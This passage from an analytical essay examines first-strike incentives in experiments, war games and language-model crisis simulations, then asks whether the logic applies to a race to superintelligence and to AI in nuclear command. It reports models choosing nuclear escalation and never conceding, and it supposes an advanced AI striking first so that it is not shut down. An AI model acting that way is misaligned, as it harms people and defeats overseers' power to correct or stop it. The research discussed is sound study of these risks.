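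In a second version, one player began half a rocket ahead, which made equality impossible. Strikes occurred in 21 of 30 pairs. A narrow lead was the most dangerous, since 15 of the 21 strikes happened when the players were half a rocket apart. In seven of the nine peaceful pairs, the gap was at least one and a half rockets. A leader with a wide margin can wait to see whether the other side starts to catch up. The statistical study of emerging nuclear powers, by contrast, suggested that a rival drawing level is not particularly dangerous. But a single purchase in the laboratory could reverse the lead within one round, whereas real arsenals take years to build.

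Strikes were less common when players could trade. In a third version, unequal pairs could agree each round to split seven dollars instead of keeping their separate earnings, which always added up to less. Only 7 of 26 pairs had a strike, probably because ruining a partner meant losing the gains from future deals.

Secrecy helped even more. When players could not see each other's rockets, only three of 29 pairs had a strike, and one of those was a mistake. In 16 pairs, one player was ahead without knowing it, and none of those players struck. This supports Waltz's view that an attacker who cannot be sure of success will hold back, and it counts against Oppenheimer's hope that publishing the size of arsenals would make peace safer. However, these players had no spies or satellites, and Wohlstetter objected that a real attacker may know more about the victim's weaknesses than the victim does.

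Retaliation was also automatic, so a strike between equals ruined both players. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would believe a threat of retaliation that the victim might not carry out.

These games are good evidence that fear alone can make ordinary people attack someone who means them no harm, but poor evidence of how often leaders would do so. The players were mostly students who had no history with each other, and the worst outcome was a smaller payment. These small stakes could make attacks more common, because people may strike more casually when nobody can die, or less common, because people may be less afraid.

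A public game in September 2021 ended without an attack. The forums LessWrong and the EA Forum each gave 100 trusted users a code that would take down the other forum's front page for the rest of the day. Users of the attacked forum would have had an hour to retaliate. Some recipients publicly promised to retaliate, and one said they had deleted their code but admitted that they could not prove it, which illustrates premise 4. But each code could be traced to its holder, so an attacker would have faced an annoyed community. The year before, in a version where codes took down LessWrong's own front page, a hoax message tricked one of about 270 holders into using their code, and that one mistake was enough to take the page down, as in the unilateralist's curse.

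### Officials, experts and the public

War games use players who are more like the people who would decide whether to strike. In the 2018 article *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, the political scientist Reid Pauly examined declassified records of games that experienced American officials and officers played during the Cold War. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot fully explain their reluctance. They also worried about their country's reputation, setting a precedent, and whether the weapons would do any good.

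One exception is Proud Prophet, a large American game in 1983 in which the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly took part. The strategist Paul Bracken later wrote that limited nuclear strikes by the Western side led to an all-out exchange with about half a billion dead in the game. Nitze had predicted much the same escalation when he objected to Schelling's memo on bargaining with nuclear weapons. One game cannot show how likely this outcome is, but it does show that senior people following real plans could escalate that far.

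War games have their own bias toward restraint, because players who hold back lose no real territory and their colleagues are watching. The umpires also decide what each side learns and how the enemy reacts. Many of the games began with a regional crisis in which nuclear weapons were one option among several. These games are therefore better tests of the reluctance to escalate a conventional war than of what officials would do if they believed enemy missiles were about to destroy their country's missiles.

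The public may be less restrained than the officials. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as expected American military deaths rose. Some who were appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians might support it if the alternative was an attack that would kill millions. That choice resembles the one in the simple model of a first strike, but survey respondents decide within a few minutes, without advisers or responsibility for the result.

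### AI models in a nuclear crisis

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can play crisis games far more often than officials can. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but could do something else.

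At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and threats as well as attacks. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of these actions, and after 18 percent of actions at or above the level of tactical use.

The 25 percent figure is limited evidence for Payne's conclusion that nuclear threats rarely deterred, because it mostly measures whether a threat could make an opponent retreat from a fight already under way, which is harder than preventing an attack. The all-out attacks are a better test of deterrence. There were three, all in games with a deadline. Gemini 3 Flash chose one deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step, but a rule that represented accidents by sometimes making a model's action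 more extreme turned it into an all-out attack.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. So a side that backed down after an opponent's threat usually lost territory. An all-out attack counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn. A side that attacked alone could therefore win, which would be impossible against a state with a secure second strike.

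Deadlines made this worse. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in the open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models. When the game had a fixed last turn, it used them every time and won six games out of eight. Nobody can retaliate after the last turn of a game. Leaders in a real crisis may face deadlines, but the enemy's submarines could still retaliate after the deadline had passed.

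Escalation depended on the models' tendencies as well as the rules. In a scenario about defending an ally, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of all-out nuclear attack within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. This counts against the strong conclusion's assumption that the situation forces any sensible player to strike.

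### A game in which only one side ever launched

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tested 15 models, most of them newer, in a war game on a small grid. Each side mines resources, builds units and tries to destroy the enemy's base. Of the 54 matches, 46 ended with a nuclear launch, and in all 46 only the winner launched.

Ricci explains that the game's rules largely produce this result, so it is not clear evidence of 46 failures of deterrence. A side can launch once it has a working silo, has found the enemy's base and has saved 25 units of uranium. Its opponent can never see how much uranium it has, and a launch stays secret until the bomb goes off at the end of the turn. The match then ends, so the slower side never gets a turn to retaliate. Both sides can launch only if both are ready and choose the same turn.

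The scoring also makes waiting pointless. A win is worth three points, a draw one, and both defeat and mutual destruction zero. A side that is ready to launch will score zero if the enemy launches that turn, whatever it does itself, and will win if it launches and the enemy doesn't. Ricci calls a launch "a bet, not a guaranteed win", but launching never scores less than waiting. An agreed peace gives each side one point, while an even chance of winning is worth one and a half. Only one match ended in peace.

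The game is therefore much closer to Bostrom's imagined "safe first strike" than to the Cold War. It shows that capable models find and act on an incentive to strike first when the rules provide one. It cannot show whether a threat of retaliation would deter them, because the game had none. Ricci later added a warning for any player who could see the enemy's silo, but only two matches included it, and neither loser saw a silo before the launch.

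### Why the results disagree

Students strike often, officials seldom do, and AI models use nuclear weapons in almost every game. What happens to the attacker in each game explains much of this difference. Half the players pushed the button when a strike was final and the attacker lost little by it. Every winner who used nuclear weapons in Ricci's matches launched under similar conditions. No students struck when they could see that a strike would ruin them too.

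The rules do not explain everything, though. Pauly's officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against countries that could not retaliate with their own, while Payne's models treated tactical nuclear weapons as a normal military tool. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear and horror that restrain people, or that the nuclear taboo may only look strong because no great-power crisis has tested it enough. The models may also have been trying to win a game that gave points for escalating. No human players took part under the same rules, so the tournament cannot distinguish between these explanations.

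Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that made a fairer comparison by giving national security experts and language models the same fictional conflict between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by small changes to the scenario. So at least part of the difference between people and models seems to come from the players rather than the crisis they are given.

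The war games are probably the best guide to how real leaders would act in most crises, when a government can wait, negotiate or fight with ordinary weapons. The button game is more relevant to the rarer and worse crises in which leaders believe an attack may be minutes away and their own weapons would not survive it. Pauly's officials were seldom in that position, and the students who were in it struck between a fifth and half of the time.

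## Does the argument hold for advanced AI?

Nobody has built superintelligence, so there is no history of rivals controlling it against which to test the argument. What "using" the technology would mean is also less clear. A government could order a superintelligent system to disarm its rival, or it could switch on a poorly tested system for fear that the rival will do so first. It could also attack the rival's laboratories before either side has finished, which would be closer to Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria than to a nuclear first strike.

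### The five premises

The most likely rival holders are the United States and China, though a company would also count if no government could stop it from using its system. But premise 1 may not stay true for long. People who fear superintelligence often expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one faster than people could. A country that started a few months early might end up years ahead, and would then have no rival to fear. So the pressure to move first would probably be greatest before anyone had superintelligence, while both sides thought they might lose the race.

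A lead that large is also the main reason to think the pressure could be worse than with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attacker has to worry about submarines it cannot find. A superintelligent system might find them, shoot down any surviving missiles and disable the command network, leaving the other side with no second strike. In the simple model of a first strike, that makes *F* tiny. If a holder would lose 2 by striking first and 100 by being struck, it does better to strike as soon as it thinks an attack is more than 2 percent likely. Premises 2 and 3 would then both be true, and no holder could rely on a second strike to deter an attack.

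Premise 4 looks stronger too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could each conclude that they would win a war. But advanced AI might also help to monitor arms control agreements, and it might let governments make binding commitments, which would ease Fearon's commitment problem. To make such a commitment, a country would have to hand enforcement to a system that it could not overrule and that its rival would trust, and nobody yet knows how to build one.

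Premise 5 may be false, because a race to superintelligence might last only a few years. But even a short race could be dangerous. If the chance of disaster were 5 percent each month, the chance of a disaster within two years would be about 71 percent.

### The suicide region

The finance scholar David Tan uses a formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) to argue that fear of catastrophe restrains nuclear rivals but not rivals in an AI race.

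In the nuclear case, a country that strikes first has a chance *p* of destroying the enemy's arsenal and winning something worth *V*. If the strike fails, retaliation does damage *D*. The strike itself costs *I* either way. On average, striking is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*, while waiting is worth zero because both sides survive. Striking is better only if *V* is above

*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*.

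Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. If most of the enemy's weapons would survive, so that *p* is 0.1, the threshold is 91/0.1 = 910, and victory would have to be worth about nine times the damage from retaliation. If *p* is 0.95, the threshold is 6/0.95, or about 6.3.

In the AI race, *p* is the chance that the winner's system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended. If it is aligned, whoever deploys first gains *V* and the other side gets nothing. If it isn't, everyone loses *D* in the disaster that follows, including the country that waited. Deploying first is therefore worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*, and waiting while the rival deploys is worth −(1 − *p*)*D*. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases and cancels, so the threshold for *V* is *I*/*p*, however large *D* is.

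| *p* | Nuclear threshold, *D* = 100 | Nuclear threshold, *D* = 200 | AI race threshold, any *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 910 | 1,810 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 202 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 6.3 | 11.6 | 1.1 |

Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes that would lead a country to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. With *p* at 0.5 and *D* at 100, that range runs from 2 to 102. If the prize is worth 20, a country loses 41 on average by deploying and 50 by waiting. A larger *D* widens the region because it lowers the expected payoff of deploying without making waiting more attractive by comparison.

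The algebra is correct, but Tan assumes that a nuclear power that waits will not be attacked, while the rival in the AI case is certain to deploy. A nuclear power that was certain it would be attacked would also have little reason to wait.

Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *r* if the first country holds back, and that otherwise nothing happens. The threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*. With *p* at 0.5 and *D* at 100, the threshold is 2 if the rival is certain to deploy, 12 if *r* is 0.9, and 52 if *r* is 0.5. So *D* drops out only when each side is certain that the other will deploy even if it holds back itself.

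Tan answers that the race is already under way, so each side should assume that the other will keep accelerating. That may be true of AI in general, but it is less clear for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to build it.

The model understates the pressure in another respect. It assigns a payoff of zero, the same as peace, to a country that loses the race to an aligned rival, although Tan describes the loser as completely dominated. If domination instead has a payoff of −50, the threshold at *r* = 0.5 falls from 52 to 27.

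Fear of disaster can speed up the race. Suppose a government thinks its own system has a 60 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's has only a 50 percent chance. If *D* is 100, deploying first reduces the expected damage by 10, which is more than the cost of deploying. If that government is sure the rival will deploy otherwise, it should go first even if the prize is worth nothing. Each government can believe its own system is more likely to be aligned, though at most one of them is right. Tan links this to the unilateralist's curse and quotes heads of AI companies who justify their part in the race in similar terms.

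One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. If the loser were guaranteed half, neither side would gain by going first. In the example with *p* at 0.5, guaranteeing the loser 49.5 percent would be enough to stop anyone from deploying earlier than is best for everyone. But a winner with overwhelming power could refuse to share. Tan also thinks inspection would make a race more stable early on but less stable near the end, because a country that could see its rival was about to finish might rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own.

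Other modellers are more hopeful. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Tan cites a similar result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Players in the Abraham, Kavner and Moon model decide whether to race, while Tan's are already racing. Together, the models suggest that fear of a shared disaster can keep a race from starting but does little to stop one in which neither side expects the other to hold back.

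### The Manhattan Trap

Tan's race ends when somebody deploys, but a war could end it earlier. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. If both are true, they argue, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, because afterwards would be too late.

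They see three ways to avoid this danger. The rivals might not realise what was at stake, but that contradicts the case for racing. The project might stay secret, but this is unlikely because it would need enormous data centres. Or the rivals might think they could win the race themselves, which would mean a close race that the United States might lose.

This is a good argument against anyone who wants to race because they think the lead would be decisive. Someone who expects a smaller advantage can reject the argument, but they also have less reason to race.

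Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same, so inspection would not need to be close to perfect.

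The result depends almost entirely on the value of 2 assigned to winning against a rival who held back. If that value were 9, a country would need to be more than 50 percent sure of the rival's restraint before holding back itself. If it were 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and inspection would help only if it led to punishment. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they think the winner would risk war, loss of control over its system and the end of its own democracy. A leader who discounts those dangers would set it much higher.

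### Many people with obedient AIs

Suppose engineers solve alignment, at least in the limited sense that each AI obeys its owner, and nobody stops other people from getting their own. The number of holders then grows, and eventually one of them might tell an AI to hide, build factories in secret, improve itself and take over once it is strong enough. If the first to try this would probably win, each holder has a reason to try before the others do.

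One objection is that if a single AI could easily defeat all the others, the first holder could have stopped anyone else from getting one. If that was too difficult, a later attacker would face the same difficulty. So the argument works only if attacking becomes easier over time or the first holder could stop the others but doesn't. New inventions might make attacking easier, and the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

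AI systems might also be able to retaliate after an attack that would destroy a government, because they can copy themselves to many places and an attacker would have to find every copy. But the same ability could weaken deterrence. A commenter on the forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that an AI might accept losing 99 percent of its own side if the remaining 1 percent could rebuild and the enemy was gone. In Van Evera's terms, such a holder would not care about casualties. The post's author adds that human leaders might also become more careless with civilian lives once machines did all the work.

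### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the pressure to strike first can prevent a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids aggressively for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They say states already face this situation by default, and that governments should make it more stable.

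The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a country practising MAIM threatens to attack before its rival has done anything violent. This would be a preventive strike, although it might involve only computer viruses. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, acknowledge the difference. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and argue that critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation. For example, sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim never learns who did it.

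They wrote this in September 2025, before the much larger war of 2026. Unlike China and the United States, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the country that might attack:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (70 percent).
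2. If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
3. If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. So if China attacked, there would be a two in five chance of a dangerous confrontation. Delaney's possible attacks start with hacking and cutting cables and escalate through assassinating researchers and conventional missile strikes. The most extreme are nuclear explosions high above the United States, meant to destroy electronics, in which case the race for advanced AI would lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

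#### Can a rival see what is happening?

Satellites can detect a large data centre but not what its computers are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM relies too heavily on counting chips, computing power and data centres, because a better algorithm could matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors' models. Research spread over many laboratories is also hard to track, and spies sent to monitor a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

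The article warns that a government might miss a real breakthrough, or might attack a data centre that was only going to run ordinary cloud services. Suppose that one suspicious project in twenty is a real bid for superintelligence, and that spies identify nine out of ten real bids but also raise the alarm about one in ten harmless projects. About two-thirds of the alarms would be false. Schelling's reciprocal fear could make such mistakes more likely.

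Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, and the kind of inspections they recommend would help. They also note that intelligence agencies already spy on AI companies, whose security is poor. But MAIM adds to the danger if it makes governments more willing to act on what they think they have seen.

#### Does sabotage work?

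At present it probably would, for a while. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. States could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Delaney expects the leading country to respond by protecting its data centres or spreading the work over many sites, though either would take time and money.

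Such protection could make the situation more dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks. A rival that could no longer slow a project quietly would have to accept it or start a war. Delaney concludes that anyone who favours MAIM should want governments to build data centres in remote places and avoid making them too secure. This would limit deaths from an attack, but poor security would also make AI models easier to steal, which could increase the number of holders.

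Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone even if it is credible. A country that stops its project loses about as much as one that carries on and is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the attacks would become steadily more severe, and that guarding against them would slow the project anyway. Their answer works if the later attacks would harm the country more than losing the project would, but those attacks are also the most likely to start a war.

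#### Is there a line to cross?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, according to most projections, it would take months to years.

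The vagueness of the line seems a bigger problem than the speed. Companies are handing more and more of their research to AI, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible. Delaney notes that a country could increase its computing power and the size of its projects gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but they have no comparable measure of how much of a laboratory's research its AI systems do.

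A vague red line can still deter. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. That works for routine provocations, where each side has had many chances to learn how the other reacts, but a race to superintelligence might happen only once.

### Would anyone really attack?

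Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would lower the risk of a preventive war but make them slower to guard against losing control of the technology. But a government that could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's laboratories might risk war, as Kennedy did over Cuba. A crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, would make an attack more likely.

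The nuclear record supports both their doubt and worry, because governments have considered preventive attacks on nuclear-armed rivals but have never carried one out. Hacking and minor sabotage are much easier to imagine, because states already hack each other and can deny it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the great powers rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. That would be safer if it worked, but it requires some of the trust that is missing under premise 4.

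### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

The case for a decisive lead depends on whether superintelligence could take away a rival's nuclear weapons. If it couldn't, the loser of the AI race could still threaten to destroy the winner's cities, and losing would be much less frightening.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment doubt that AI could end nuclear deterrence (*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, 80,000 Hours interview, 2026). Submarines are the hardest target. Radar hardly works through seawater, so searchers have to listen, and the oceans are vast, noisy and getting noisier. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and pick out faint signals that people would miss, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as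 decoys.

An attacker would have to find all the submarines at once. If ten were at sea and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten would be about 60 percent. At 99 percent each, it would be about 90 percent. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

Missile launchers that travel by road look more vulnerable, because AI is good at searching satellite pictures. But the defender can hide them cheaply by covering roads with netting, building decoys, and moving the launchers at night or under cloud.

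Winter-Levy and Lalwani take cyberattacks on command networks most seriously. An attack might only need to delay the order to retaliate long enough for the attacker to find the remaining launchers. But nobody could test such an attack on the real network without risking a nuclear war, and some countries have arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister for this purpose, and the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter.

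They conclude that a 95 percent effective first strike would change very little. It would leave Russia with about 220 warheads and China with about 31, by Kristensen and Korda's figures. A president would have to launch hundreds of weapons based on an AI system's prediction that an untried operation would succeed perfectly.

Fearon also thinks that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. His essay appears in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

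On the other side, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a successful first strike possible. Such an attack could begin and end a great-power war within hours. In the best version of this argument, the attacker combines several imperfect methods. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers it unlikely that an attacker could destroy every weapon or intercept every missile, but more plausible that it could destroy enough weapons and intercept enough missiles for the strike to succeed.

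If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of a country's warheads and defences stopped 90 percent of the rest, Russia would still get about 22 warheads through and China about three, enough to destroy several cities. If both percentages rose to 99, neither country could count on getting even one through.

Reaching those figures would take years of building as well as clever designs. The post estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to be reasonably sure of stopping one North Korean missile of a recent type. A rival could see the interceptors being launched and respond by building more missiles, attacking the unfinished system or delivering a bomb another way, such as smuggling it in by ship.

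The post therefore treats nuclear weapons mainly as a way to gain time, and the outcome varies by country. China could use that time to improve its AI and protect its arsenal, so the United States probably could not disarm it. Russia has many more warheads but very little AI industry, and might slowly lose influence as the economies of the leading AI countries grew. Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

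Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more convincing about a deliberate first strike against a great power, because the attacker needs near certainty and has no way to get it. They accept that very fast progress could at times leave one country's arsenal exposed until the country adapted. Its government might not know, because a rival's use of AI to analyse satellite pictures is nearly undetectable.

Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make governments quick to fire in a crisis. AI might therefore raise the risk of nuclear war long before it could help a country win one.

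### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

No theory of AI rivalry is as developed as the theory of nuclear deterrence. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* therefore recommends that strategists keep using Cold War ideas, but with care. Three differences between AI and nuclear rivalry matter most for the "pulled pin" argument.

A nuclear attack is a single event that everybody would recognise, whereas AI research continues every day, and the same systems that might lead to superintelligence also write software and earn money. A government gives up very little by leaving a missile in its silo, but holding back on AI means losing some of those benefits. A promise to hold back on AI is therefore harder to keep than a promise not to launch a missile, and easier to break unnoticed.

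An intelligence explosion could also leave rivals less time to adapt, by compressing decades of military invention into a few years. Rival nuclear powers had about fifteen years, from the first Soviet test to the mid-1960s, to build forces that could survive an attack. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence lasted partly because each new weapon arrived slowly enough for the other side to adapt.

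Finally, an advanced AI system, unlike a bomb, could have aims of its own. If people feared that a system was about to escape their control, they would have a reason to shut it down, and a system that expected this would have a reason to act first. Rendall and colleagues note that both might then have an incentive to strike, even if both would prefer to cooperate. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not remove that danger, because the rival would be the AI system itself.

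### AI in nuclear command

AI could make nuclear war more likely even without superintelligence. It can already help officers interpret warning data and plan responses, and Rendall and colleagues worry that competition will lead some governments to let it decide whether to launch. Several governments have given assurances that they won't. A weaker state that feared losing its arsenal might still be tempted, because a machine could order retaliation before an attack killed the people in charge.

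The machine's judgement may be unreliable. Opponents can manipulate AI systems with misleading inputs, and in Payne's crisis games language models used tactical nuclear weapons far more readily than officials had in earlier war games. A system that only gives advice could have nearly the same effect as one that makes the decision itself if an officer had four or five minutes to decide and no other information. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers avoided disaster by checking the warnings against separate sensors. That check would be much less useful if one AI system had already combined all the data.

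The usual safeguard is to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person makes the final decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or rules, or held sustained talks about how to apply it. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the United States, Russia and China are adding AI to their nuclear systems without having agreed on what meaningful human control would require. A Biden-era US declaration on responsible military AI remains in place but seems to get little attention.

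The Arms Control Association suggests starting with a formal commitment by the main nuclear powers to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to a person. It would be easy to sign, since none of them has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a war by mistake. But an inspector could hardly check a rival's command software without learning how to attack it. Even a government that kept its word might give the person too little time to disagree with the machine.

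## Would a single centre of control be safer?

If the danger comes from having several holders, the obvious remedy is to have only one. Russell wanted a world government for this reason, and Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis suggests a similar remedy because it counts weak global governance as part of the danger. Governments have seriously tried to put nuclear technology under a single authority only once, in 1946, when the United States had the only atomic bombs and the Soviet Union was trying to build its first.

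### The Baruch Plan

Consultants led by Oppenheimer drafted the original scheme for the State Department in March 1946. They thought inspection alone would fail, because a country could use much of the same equipment for power stations or for bombs. They proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any country caught running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants also wanted to spread the plants among several countries, so that a collapse of the Authority would not leave one country with all of them.

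President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch made it tougher. His speech of 14 June to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of any country that built a bomb, seized one of the Authority's plants or obstructed its work. No great power would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the whole system was working.

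Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would first ban atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. A cable from the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) reports that Britain, Canada, China, Brazil and Mexico all supported the American approach that day.

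Each proposal would have left the other side exposed. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States went on making bombs. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that Moscow's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted it to give up both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. The survey would also have shown American bombers where to strike. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Both plans faced Fearon's commitment problem, because neither government could credibly promise to keep its side of the bargain after the other had gone first.

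Both delegations argued at length about the veto, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider strategically irrelevant because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it regardless of the Security Council's rules. Moscow's deeper objection was that the Authority would be under American influence. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan in October as a device for keeping the American monopoly. In November Stalin did approve a call for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system.

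The Commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw no urgency in negotiating it away. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that only radically different circumstances could have produced an agreement. Even friendlier leaders would have struggled to agree on inspections, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would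 have made the Soviet Union easier to attack.

### Getting from several holders to one

A holder that is about to lose its weapons to a monopoly has a reason to use them while it can. If, in the simple model of a first strike, it would lose 60 by striking first and 100 by being struck, it should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 60 percent likely. If it also expects to lose 50 by submitting to the new monopoly, the threshold falls to (60 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 20 percent. Heinlein's Eurasian Union is in this position when it bombs Manhattan after Washington orders every country to disarm.

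The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs in 1946, so the pressure to use them arose in the United States. In his 1949 book *If Russia Strikes*, the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum under which Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan or the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear plants. His proposal risked starting an atomic war to impose a plan meant to prevent one. Washington did not follow this advice even when Moscow could not retaliate in kind, and the same ultimatum to a nuclear power today would be far more dangerous.

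A voluntary transfer would avoid the ultimatum, but its last steps would still be risky, because hiding weapons gives a greater advantage as arsenals shrink. Twenty hidden warheads matter little when each side has 1,500, but they would give one side a monopoly if the other had given up all of its own.

Some danger would remain after the last warhead was gone. Baruch warned that a country could seize one of the Authority's plants and build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Other countries with Authority plants on their territory would then have to seize them too, and whoever finished first could threaten the rest. Premise 3 would be true of this race to rearm, but a year's warning leaves much more time for diplomacy than a missile attack does.

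### What a secure monopoly might offer

Once a single centre of control was firmly in place, it would have no rival to fear, so use-or-lose pressure and the danger from false alarms would disappear.

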